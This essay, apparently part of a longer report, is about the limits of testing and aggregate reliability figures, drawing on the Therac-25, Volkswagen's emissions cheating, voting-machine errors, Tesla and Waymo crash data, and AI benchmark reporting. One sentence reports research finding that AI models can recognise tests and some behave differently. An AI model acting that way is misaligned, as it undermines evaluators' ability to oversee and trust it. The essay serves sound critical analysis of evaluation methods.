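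A company might also cite its record with earlier products as evidence that the next one will succeed. If its method has succeeded all n times, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure similarity between programs.

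Unlike testing, mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. But proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time.

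Combining clean tests with a good company record and a proof justifies more confidence than any one of them. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but expect the gain to be modest. They advise designing the larger system so that it depends less on its software, for instance by adding a separate, simple safety mechanism. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

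Both papers are more than thirty years old, and computers have become much faster since. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that testers can now run very large numbers of simulated trials. The results then depend on how accurate the simulation is and how reliably a program marks each answer. A billion trials with no recorded failures prove little if the marking program would have missed the failures. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow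 a standard.

Engineers still disagree about what to do when testing cannot confirm a failure probability. Some want to stop using failure probabilities for design faults, because they think demanding them wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that without numbers the two sides cannot settle whose methods give better assurance. Their position implies that if a data sheet quotes a failure rate far below three divided by the hours of testing, most of the claim rests on something other than the tests, and the reader should ask what that is.

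### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

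The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the smaller failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion (10⁻¹¹), and of it selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion (4 × 10⁻⁹). Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. AECL had also left out programming errors, partly because it believed that extensive testing had reduced them. The two probabilities apparently covered only faults in the computer's hardware.

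AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant hours of use. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one per 900 hours. The software started its tasks every tenth of a second, so we could generously count each tenth as a separate trial. The limit would then be about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per trial, still 3,000 times the smaller of AECL's two probabilities.

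After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected one of the switches that signaled to the computer whether the right equipment was in the path of the beam. AECL changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of at least 100,000. Yet AECL admitted in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably to blame. If so, AECL's calculation about the switches did little to measure the danger to patients.

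The figure did affect how a hospital treated the next warning. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped red marks on her hip after treatment. The staff looked into several explanations, including her heating pad. The hospital's physicist, whom Leveson and Turner quote, later wrote that AECL's letter had claimed such a large improvement in safety that the staff did not believe she had received an overdose.

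A hospital in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an overdose put an upper limit of 0.6%, or one patient in 167, on the overdose rate. In March and April 1986, two men there received overdoses and died. In each case the operator had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. If an operator made the correction quickly enough, the software could set up one part of the machine for the old entry and another part for the new one.

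The rule of three assumes a constant chance of failure, but this operator had become faster with practice, so the chance had probably risen while the record stayed clean. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first accident and found nothing. After the second, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator and found that the fault depended on the operator's speed. More hours of testing at a slower pace would not have revealed it.

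An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it and made unusual corrections at the keyboard. Nobody suffered an overdose, because the Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits that stopped the beam. Its good safety record was evidence about the software and those circuits together. AECL reused some of the software in the Therac-25 but relied less on independent hardware protection.

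The record of failures was also incomplete. At Tyler, the machine displayed a dose far below the prescribed one while it delivered a massive overdose, because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. The hospital's physicist said that AECL's staff told him they knew of no other overdoses, although AECL knew of at least the Hamilton accident. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If people report only one failure in a hundred, the limit after n uses without a report rises from 3/n to 300/n. Leveson and Turner also report that when users later asked AECL for a printed audit trail to help them diagnose faults, its representative replied that the machine did not have enough memory.

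In its later analysis, AECL assigned every kind of software event the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, and justified it by the software's historical performance. In the sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. They still see value in the fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. This time AECL also added hardware interlocks that could stop the beam without relying on the computer, so their protection did not depend on whether 10⁻⁴ was correct.

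### When tests differ from use

Volkswagen gave regulators test results that were accurate but badly misleading. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

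No number of laboratory tests would have exposed this. In the rule of three, n counts only trials run under the conditions of use, and none of the laboratory tests on these cars were. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Rivest raises the same problem with parallel testing of voting machines. In a parallel test, officials set some machines aside on election day, enter votes they wrote down in advance, and check that the totals match. Malicious software could be programmed to cheat only after a signal from an accomplice among the real voters, such as an odd sequence of key presses. The machines under test would never receive the signal and would count perfectly. Rivest also considers the method impractical for detecting errors in an outcome, because officials would have to repeat it very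 thoroughly at every election.

Research from 2025 and 2026 indicates that AI models can often recognise when someone is testing them, and that some then behave differently.

Test conditions can unintentionally differ from conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because users put different demands on it. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. An AI developer who tests a chatbot with short questions in English has the same problem if its users upload long documents in Portuguese.

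A reader can ask how the testers chose their cases and whether the system could have told the test cases apart from real ones. Testers can make this harder by drawing cases from actual use. They can also measure the system while it does its normal work, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars.

### Trusting what nobody has inspected

One might object that it is unreasonable to demand more of an AI system that reports only aggregate figures than of a telephone network. Most people make telephone calls and board aircraft without inspecting the software, and for most of them this is sensible.

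Telephone users do have evidence, however, because they find out when a call fails. Littlewood and Strigini mention that switches in the American Bell telephone system reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew how reliable the switches were because very many of them were in service. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never see such a fault. With 10,000 machines in use, each fault would show up about twice a year.

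Outcomes can replace inspection when they are frequent, come from real use, and are visible to people other than the supplier. A navigation app meets these conditions because its users soon notice if it sends them to the wrong street. Voters can't see whether a paperless voting machine recorded their votes correctly, so years of apparently smooth elections are no substitute for software independence, which means that an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

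A product's reputation can be good evidence about one kind of failure and weak evidence about another. Programmers who use an AI model to write code quickly notice when the code doesn't run, and millions of such experiences give a fair idea of how often this happens. But they may not find out about a security hole until an attacker uses it, which may take years or never happen, so the model's reputation among programmers is weak evidence about how often its code has security holes.

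Evidence from use is also available only after people have taken the risk. This hardly matters for a navigation app, but the first patients treated with a new radiotherapy machine can be injured by faults that nobody has found yet. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could accept a less demanding requirement for some systems when they first enter service. They regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than they can prove.

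An update can make an old record much less informative. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. Suppose a supplier advertises ten million hours without a failure but changed the software 20,000 hours ago. A cautious buyer who knows nothing about the change would apply the rule of three to only the last 20,000 hours, which gives a maximum failure rate of one per 6,700 hours instead of one per 3.3 million. If the supplier can show that the change affected only the colour of a warning light, the buyer can reasonably give the older hours more weight.

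## Asking for the figure to be broken down

A buyer can ask for a figure to be broken down, for example into failures before and after an update. The parts are often easier to check than the total, because an error that goes unnoticed in a large total can give a small part an impossible value. A breakdown can also show that a comparison which looks favourable overall is unfavourable in every part.

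### Parts that cannot be right

On the night of the November 2000 US presidential election, election workers in Volusia County, Florida, fed the memory card from precinct 216 into the county's central computer, and an observer noticed that Al Gore's total had gone down. The elections supervisor ordered a review of every precinct. Meyer reported in *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call* that 412 people had voted in precinct 216, but the computer gave George W. Bush 2,813 votes there and Gore minus 16,022, so anyone could see that both counts were wrong without understanding the software.

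The same error looked plausible in the statewide total. The two false counts added about 19,000 votes to Bush's lead, no matter how the 412 people really voted. According to Meyer, the television networks' models had him more than 50,000 votes ahead with about 180,000 left to count, when his real lead was closer to 30,000. The networks declared him the winner in Florida and later had to withdraw the call. CBS News' *Why Network Calls Were Wrong* describes a letter to Congress in which the president of CBS News named the Volusia error as one of the causes.

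Meyer gives the precinct's true result as 22 votes for Bush, 193 for Gore and one for Ralph Nader. These add up to 216, not 412. Unless nearly half the voters left the presidential race blank or chose someone else, at least one of the published numbers is wrong, so the correction fails the same kind of check as the original.

A similar check exposed an error in Schaerbeek, in Brussels, during the Belgian election of 18 May 2003. Voters made their choices on a machine that stored them on a magnetic card, and a computer attached to the ballot box read the cards and counted the votes. One candidate was recorded with more votes than their party list, which should have been impossible because each voter chose one list and could mark individual candidates only on that list.

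A panel of experts, whose report the Belgian Chamber of Representatives published, examined the disks from each polling station and traced the problem to a single station. Officials then recounted that station's magnetic cards, and the candidate's total fell by 4,096. Computers store counts in binary, and the 13th binary digit has a value of 2¹², or 4,096, so changing it from 0 to 1 raises the count by exactly that amount.

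The experts found no fault in the computer and no program instruction that could have caused the change, and they could not reproduce it. They concluded that the digit had very probably flipped spontaneously in the computer's memory, and noted that the software had no second count or cross-check to catch the error. If the seventh digit had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained only 64 votes. The count might then have stayed below the list's total, and nobody would have had a reason to look at the cards.

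Officials can also compare each part with a count from another source. After the Belgian elections of June 2024, the experts who oversee electronic voting found many polling stations where the numbers of votes and voters did not match, as The Brussels Times reported in *'Not ruled out' that errors in electronic voting impacted Belgian election results*. At least 2,171 people had received the wrong electronic ballot. In a national total, stations with too many votes could have cancelled out stations with too few.

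### A comparison that reverses

Suppose that a company compares its driving system with human drivers and obtains these invented figures:

| | Driving system | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9 crashes in 9 million miles (1.0 per million) | 16 crashes in 20 million miles (0.8 per million) |
| City | 6 crashes in 1 million miles (6.0 per million) | 400 crashes in 80 million miles (5.0 per million) |
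| All roads | 15 crashes in 10 million miles (1.5 per million) | 416 crashes in 100 million miles (4.16 per million) |

Overall, the system looks 2.8 times safer than people, yet its crash rate is higher than theirs both on motorways and in cities. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the system drives 90% of its miles on motorways, where crashes are rare for everyone, while people drive 80% of theirs in cities.

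To remove the effect of road type, the reader can work out how many crashes people would have had on the system's own mix of roads:

9 × 0.8 + 1 × 5.0 = 12.2.

The system had 15 crashes, or 23% more. That difference is too small to prove that the system is worse than people, because a system with the same true crash rates as people would have 15 or more crashes about one time in four by chance. But breaking down the figure removes the 2.8-to-one advantage, which came entirely from where the system drove.

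A feature such as road type can reverse a comparison only if it affects the failure rate and the two sides have different mixes of it. If the system had also driven 80% of its miles in the city, its overall rate would have been 5.0 per million, and the overall comparison would have had the same result as the comparison for each road type.

These conditions help a reader decide which breakdown to request. For cars, the weather, the time of day and the age of the vehicle may meet them. For an AI model, it may matter what subject and language the questions are in, and whether they were already public when the developer trained it. A reader with a particular use in mind should also ask for the part of the data that most resembles that use, even if they aren't making a comparison.

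Some breakdowns make a comparison worse. Suppose the company separates crashes in which its system was in control until impact from those in which the driver took over a few seconds earlier. Drivers tend to take over when the system is getting into trouble, so many of the system's failures would be counted as the drivers'. The reader should prefer breakdowns by features that were settled before the system could affect them.

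### What Tesla and Waymo publish

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes a car while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. In 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. By these figures, driving with supervised FSD is about eight times safer than average US driving.

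Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which the company prepared to support its application for approval in Europe, gives more detail. In North America in 2025, highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles, against 46% of the miles that people drove by hand in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* quotes Tesla's baseline rates of one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, switching from the hand-driven cars' mix of roads to FSD's mix would reduce collisions by about 17% even if no one drove better. Road type therefore explains some, but far from all, of FSD's advantage.

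The choice of comparison group makes a larger difference. Tesla reports that FSD's rate of major collisions was 69% lower than that of hand-driven Teslas with active safety features on main through roads, 50% lower on busier town streets and 40% lower on minor local roads. FSD's rate is lower on every class of road, so the breakdown does not reverse the result. But the rate for these hand-driven Teslas is between 1.7 and 3.2 times FSD's, not eight times. The dashboard covers only cars with Tesla's newer hardware, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

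Tesla acknowledges that it could not separate the fleet's miles by weather, time of day, traffic density or driving difficulty. Drivers may switch FSD on when conditions are easy, which would lower its collision rate within each class of road. The figures also describe FSD and a supervising driver together, so they don't measure how often FSD would crash without supervision.

Tesla's breakdown of the US average is weaker evidence than it appears. Tesla explains that the government's databases do not divide collisions and miles between highways and other roads in a way that matches its own data, so it split the national rate using the proportions from manually driven Teslas. If the difference in risk between highways and other roads is not the same for other American drivers as for Tesla owners, both halves of the baseline are wrong, even if the national rate is right.

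Koopman also objects that readers of Tesla's safety figures cannot tell which roads Tesla counts as highways. He contrasts Tesla's lower collision rate on highways with federal data that show a higher death rate on rural roads. This contrast doesn't show that Tesla's split is wrong, because it compares highways with rural roads and collisions with deaths. His complaint about the definition is stronger, though Tesla's dashboard partly answers it by defining highways as limited-access roads.

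Outsiders can check and build on the figures Waymo publishes about its driverless robotaxis. Waymo lists the miles its cars drove in each of five areas up to March 2026. These add up to 220.6 million, which matches the total of over 220 million in press reports. Waymo also says its cars had 47 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94%. If 47 is 94% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes and Waymo's cars had about three.

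Three is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or six. If the human figure of 50 is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. Even the lower end would be a large improvement, but a change from 94% to 92% in the next update would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Waymo's (2025) data release notes describe a file of individual crashes, each with the identifier of the report that Waymo had to file with the US road safety regulator. Anyone can look up those reports, decide which crashes to count and recalculate the rates. Nobody could do this with Tesla's dashboard, which gives event counts and miles for many categories but does not identify the events.

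Individual reports sometimes change. Fortune (2026) describes a crash in July 2025 in which a Tesla robotaxi hit an SUV at 2 miles an hour. Tesla first reported only property damage and later amended the report to say that someone had gone to hospital. An outsider with both versions could recategorize the crash and see how the totals changed.

Waymo is the only source for the mileage and partly chose the benchmark. About 45% of its reported crashes changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour, and Waymo says it cannot yet compare these reliably with human crashes because people seldom report such minor bumps. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to rural roads.

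### Results for every question

The publisher normally decides which parts to report. Item-level results let readers make that decision themselves.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential case for publishing breakdowns of aggregate figures. They cite a program that was 90% accurate at classifying faces as male or female. A breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on lighter-skinned faces would have raised its score sharply without any change to the program.

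Burnell and colleagues also describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that performed better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A breakdown by age or tumour size might not have revealed this, because the relevant group consisted of the cases that every radiologist got right. Researchers could identify that group only by comparing the system's answers with the radiologists' case by case.

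They recommend that evaluators publish every recorded result, with enough information about each test case for others to analyse it. A 2018 analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. Researchers had little to gain from the extra work, and some feared that others would find flaws in their systems or publish further discoveries before they could.

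*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a similar case and adds an archive called OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. With so many models, researchers can examine the questions as well as the answers. For each question, they calculate the correlation between the models' scores on that question and their total scores on the rest of the test. A good question has a high positive correlation, because strong models get it right more often than weak ones.

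Among 567 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, one had a correlation of 0.84. On others the correlation was close to zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these. That can happen when the answer key is wrong, when the question has two defensible answers, or when a sound question tests something unusual, so a person still has to read the question.

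The archive also exposed a problem in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. In one task, the model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to work out what Emily fears. The researchers grouped the questions by which models answered them correctly. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The deduction should be no harder for one animal than for another, so the scores seem to depend partly on which animals each model tends to name.

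Benchmark owners have found faults by checking their questions one at a time. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems and uses automatic tests to check whether a model's solution to each one works. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because of how OpenAI chose the problems, the rate among the other 362 is probably lower.

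In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Readers can drop the faulty questions and recalculate every model's score if they have item-level results. With only the old totals, they have to wait for someone to repeat the tests.

### Four costs

Publishing test questions may spoil them, because later models can score well from memory if the questions and answers end up in their training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that a public list of questions lets developers remove them from training data and lets outsiders investigate suspected leaks. This helps only if developers want to remove the questions. The paper's other suggestions are more convincing. Evaluators can keep some questions back, give access to verified researchers, or publish after a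 delay. They can also release the marks for numbered questions without the text, which is enough to compare two models question by question but not to judge whether a question is fair. Tests that have to stay permanently secret need other methods.

Breaking a figure down into small groups can expose individuals. Suppose a hospital reports a diagnostic program's errors by age and disease, and only one patient over 90 had a particular disease. Anyone who knows that patient can tell whether the program made an error on their case. The hospital might leave that cell blank, but if it reports a total of 12 errors and the other groups had 5, 4 and 3, readers can work out that the missing number is zero. It would have to merge the group with another or hide a second cell. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy will sometimes prevent the release of individual results, but point out that psychology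 and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite serious privacy problems of their own.

Small groups also produce noisy figures. On minor local roads, Tesla's European test fleet used automatic emergency braking 37 times in 54,000 miles, or 683 times per million miles. That is slightly above the rate of 654 for hand-driven Teslas, but its 95% interval runs from 481 to 941, so these data can't show which is better. On main through roads, the fleet used it once, a rate of 6.7 per million miles. The interval is wide here too, from 0.2 to 37, but the hand-driven rate was 304. A handful of events can therefore be enough to show a difference when it is very large.

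Waymo's figures for Atlanta are harder to interpret because its cars had driven only 5.4 million of their 220.6 million miles there. If serious crashes were equally common in all five areas, human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance. A fleet no safer than people would have a 30% chance of having none. Having no serious crashes in Atlanta, or just one, would therefore be weak evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are there.

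The fourth cost comes from searching through many groups. If an evaluator checks 20 groups and uses a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

assuming that the groups are independent. A critic who looks long enough will probably find a group in which the system appears to do badly. A publisher can search in the same way for a group in which it appears to do well.

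Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of groups. With 20 groups, allowing each test a 0.25% chance of a false alarm keeps the chance of any false alarm just below 5%. The evaluator then needs more data to detect a real problem in any one group. When someone finds an unexpected weakness by searching, the better response is to test that group again with new cases. An evaluator who ignored every weakness that nobody predicted would have missed the screening program's failure to detect some cancers.

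### Errors that affect every part

Breakdowns exposed the errors in Volusia and Schaerbeek because those errors were large and confined to one place, but a small error spread across every part can leave each part looking normal. Suppose a program moves 2% of all ballots from one candidate to another. In a precinct with 412 ballots, that is about eight votes. No count is negative, none exceeds the number of voters, and the precincts add up to the announced total. Across six million ballots, the program has moved 120,000 votes and changed the margin by 240,000.

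The same can happen by accident. If a car's software fails to register collisions with cyclists because those collisions don't set off the airbags, they will be missing from the figures for every class of road. Dividing the data more finely will not reveal them, because the same software produced all of the data.

In Schaerbeek, officials could identify the right polling station from the impossible count alone, but they needed the magnetic cards, which the faulty count had not changed, to get the correct number of votes.

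## What makes a record fit to check a result against

The magnetic cards that settled the Schaerbeek recount were an imperfect record. A machine wrote each card, and voters could not read the magnetic strip to check it. If the machine had stored the wrong name, the recount would have repeated the error.

A good record meets six conditions. It is made at the time of the event, by means the software under suspicion does not control. It covers every case, and nobody can alter it unnoticed. The person whose vote or money it concerns can read it, and anyone who disputes the result can inspect it. Few records meet all six, but a reader who knows which condition a record fails also knows what kind of error could go undetected.

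### Votes that left nothing to count

Carteret County, North Carolina, opened one site for early voting before the November 2004 election. The local broadcaster WRAL reported that twelve electronic booths there fed a single system that was supposed to hold just over 10,000 votes but held only about 3,000. According to a press report archived by the campaign group VotersUnite, the system stopped recording after the 3,005th voter and lost the next 4,438 ballots. The Christian Science Monitor's *Voting errors linger five weeks after election* reported that the machine displayed "memory full" but that an exhausted poll worker missed it.

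The county had no paper copies of the votes. A list of the people who voted is enough to show that votes were lost, but it can't be used to recover them.

Even the number of lost votes is slightly uncertain. *E-voting problems cause loss of votes* (Gross, 2004) gave an early figure of 4,530. A later report in the VotersUnite archive gives 7,537 early voters and 4,438 lost votes, which would leave 3,099 recorded votes, 94 more than the machine could hold.

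The lost votes could have decided the statewide race for agriculture commissioner. The News and Observer's *N.C. voting problems* (2004) reports that the Republican Steve Troxler led Britt Cobb by fewer than 2,300 votes. Cobb would have needed about 76% of the 4,438 lost votes to overturn a lead of 2,300. This was unlikely, since most of the lost ballots came from registered Republicans, but nobody could rule it out, and the state faced the possibility of rerunning the whole election.

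Asking the 4,438 people how they had voted would have been a poor substitute for a record made at the time. They would have had to give up the secrecy of their votes, and they would have known that the race might depend on their answers.

Sarasota County, Florida, had electronic records of its November 2006 votes but still could not settle a dispute over a seat in Congress. Sandler, Derr and Wallach report in *VoteBox* that one candidate won by 369 votes, while the county's paperless machines recorded more than 18,000 ballots with no vote in that race. These blanks made up 14.9% of the ballots cast on the machines, compared with between 1% and 4% in other important races.

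These percentages imply about 121,000 ballots. If 4% of those voters had deliberately skipped the race, they would have left about 4,800 blanks. So at least 13,000 people probably meant to vote in the race but have no vote on record. The losing candidate would have needed only about 51.4% of those votes to win.

Experts analysed the machines and their source code, and the loser continued to challenge the result until a congressional investigation failed to identify a cause. Investigators could test the machines later, but they could not find out what 18,000 people had pressed on election day. A blank entry in the memory looks the same whether the voter skipped the race on purpose, overlooked it on a badly designed screen, or made a choice that the machine failed to store.

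Sandler and his co-authors conclude that the machines failed to capture what Sarasota's voters wanted, whether the fault lay in the equipment or the ballot design. The gap between 14.9% and the usual rate supports this. Hand-marked ballots would have shown whether the voters or the machines had left the race blank, but not why a voter left it blank. A confusing layout can cause people to miss a race on paper too.

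### Who still votes without paper

Most American voters now have a paper record, but estimates of the share without one differ. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) estimates that in 2026, 4% of voters use paperless machines, 69% mark paper ballots by hand, and 27% use ballot-marking devices, which are usually touch screens that print a paper ballot. Votebeat's *Trump wants to ‘go back to paper ballots.’*, written early in Trump's second term, quotes two other estimates. Verified Voting, a group that tracks election equipment, said more than 95% of voters used paper, and the Brennan Center for Justice expected paper to account for about 98% of votes in November 2024.

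The sources also disagree about where the paperless machines are. Votebeat mentions Louisiana and a handful of counties in states such as Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana. Sherman (2026), in *Trump’s promise to require only paper ballots stalls*, writes that only Louisiana still has them.

Part of the disagreement may come from how people classify a third kind of machine, which stores the vote electronically and also prints a paper slip for the voter to check. The Bipartisan Policy Center's three categories add up to 100% but don't list these machines separately. If it counted them as paperless, 4% is too high. The lower limit comes from Louisiana alone, which has 2.9 million registered voters, or about 1.4% of a national total of more than 200 million. The share of voters in places with paperless machines is therefore probably between 1.4% and 4%, or very roughly 3 to 8 million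 people.

Louisiana is trying to replace its voting machines, which are about 35 years old. Wollfarth's *New Louisiana voting machines will cost $100 million* (2026) reports that manufacturers no longer make spare parts, so the state often takes them from other machines. The new system would have touch screens that print paper ballots, and its budget includes climate-controlled storage and support for risk-limiting audits. WBRZ's *Louisiana testing a new voting system* (2026) reported in July that the state expected to choose a system by the end of the year. The state did not invite certified vendors to negotiate until October, according to KEDM's *Procurement Solicitation issued for new voting system network* (2026), so the new machines will not be ready for the November 2026 elections.

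### Paper that voters do not check

Paper records can fail in ordinary ways. In a 2006 primary in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, touch-screen machines printed each voter's choices on a roll of paper. Sandler and his co-authors cite a report that found 9.6% of these records destroyed, blank or otherwise compromised. A recount from these rolls would have been incomplete, and its total could have been misleading if the damage was concentrated in certain precincts.

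Many of the voters never looked at the paper. A second report on the same primary found that they did not know they were supposed to open a panel and check the printout underneath. If a machine had printed the wrong name, its paper record would still have matched its electronic one.

Ballot-marking devices make the printout easier to see, since the voter carries it to a scanner, but the voter still has to notice any error. Bernhard and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested how often people do. They had 241 people vote in a realistic polling place, using real voting machines that they had modified to put an error in every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of participants reviewed their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

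Suppose 100,000 people vote on such machines and one candidate leads by 1,000 votes. A malicious program could reverse the result by switching about 540 votes on the printouts. If 6.6% of the affected voters noticed and voted again, officials would receive about 36 complaints and the other 504 switched votes would stand. Officials could not easily tell whether those 36 people had caught a faulty machine or pressed the wrong name. A full hand count would not correct the result, because the paper ballots would contain the switched votes.

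Participants in a mock election have less reason to check their ballots than real voters, who may do better than 6.6%. Bernhard and colleagues found that more participants caught the errors when poll workers told them to review the printout, or when they had a written list of the candidates to vote for. They caution that the improvement may still be too small to protect a close election, especially where everyone votes on these devices. If only voters who need the devices because of a disability use them, a program can affect far fewer ballots.

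### Georgia's QR codes

Georgia's ballot-marking devices print a list of the voter's choices and a QR code that stores the same choices. The scanner counts votes from the QR code, which voters cannot read. In 2024 the state legislature banned counting votes from QR codes starting July 1, 2026, but never paid for a replacement.

The machines could produce a wrong count in two ways. The QR code could differ from the printed text, so that the voter sees a correct ballot but the scanner counts a wrong vote. A hand count of the text can reveal this later. Or the machine could put the wrong name in both the QR code and the text, which only the voter can notice. Banning QR codes would fix only the first problem. Hand-marked ballots avoid both, although the scanner can still miscount them.

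Computer-security specialists and supporters of President Trump both criticize the current system, but for different reasons. AP reported that Trump claimed without evidence that Georgia's machines deleted or switched votes in 2020. Other critics argue that the machines are vulnerable to hacking and that voters cannot confirm what the code contains. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's special legislative session ends with no redistricting* (2026), the state replies that nobody could exploit the known flaws in a real election. The state has never paid for the security upgrades that would fix them. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with the machines during an election, but a vulnerability can matter before anyone exploits it.

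Joseph Kirk, who runs elections in Bartow County, says in WABE's *A last-minute change to Georgia’s ballot QR code bill* (2026) that printed ballots also leave little doubt about what the voter chose. People who mark ballots by hand sometimes make stray marks or cross out a name and choose another, so officials have to interpret more ballots in a recount. Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting still recommends that most voters mark ballots by hand and that machines count them, though he thought there was too little time to make the change in 2026.

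The legislature postponed the ban in a special session, and Governor Brian Kemp signed the new law on June 25. AP and Ballotpedia's *Georgia enacts legislation extending voting machine deadline, establishing automatic hand recounts* (2026) give the deadline only as 2028, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution gives January 1, 2028. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 3EX*, as introduced, also has January 1, 2028, so the accounts differ only in precision. The ban would take effect before the presidential election that November.

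It is less clear whether Georgia can meet the deadline. Procurement alone would take four to six months after lawmakers agree on a system, and officials would then have to install and test the equipment in 159 counties, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia is shopping for a new voting system for 2028* (2026). The director of the State Election Board wants faster action and has asked the Justice Department to prohibit counting by QR code and give the state six months to comply, according to the newspaper's *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (2026). The request does not itself change the deadline, and the board's only Democrat called it a bad-faith attempt to prepare a challenge to unwelcome results.

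In Georgia, letting outsiders inspect ballots has also put ballot secrecy at risk. The state shuffles the ballot images, but CBS News' *Georgia voting flaw raises ballot secrecy concerns weeks before midterm elections* describes a software flaw that lets someone restore the order in which they were cast. Anyone who can also work out the order of the voters from other public data can match names to ballots. The flaw does not affect the count. Officials have responded by withholding or redacting some information, which protects voters but leaves outsiders with less to check.

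### The Post Office's accounts

The British Post Office introduced a computer system called Horizon in 1999 to keep its branches' accounts. Subpostmasters, who managed the branches, recorded sales and payments on it, and the system calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Many paid the difference from their savings. More than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette.

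An invented example shows why the subpostmasters found it hard to defend themselves. Suppose a customer pays in £500 and the software records the payment twice. Horizon now expects £1,000, so the branch appears to be £500 short. Recounting the cash won't reveal the error. To prove it, the subpostmaster needs the system's record of individual transactions, and perhaps reports of the same fault at other branches, but the organisation accusing her or its supplier controls both.

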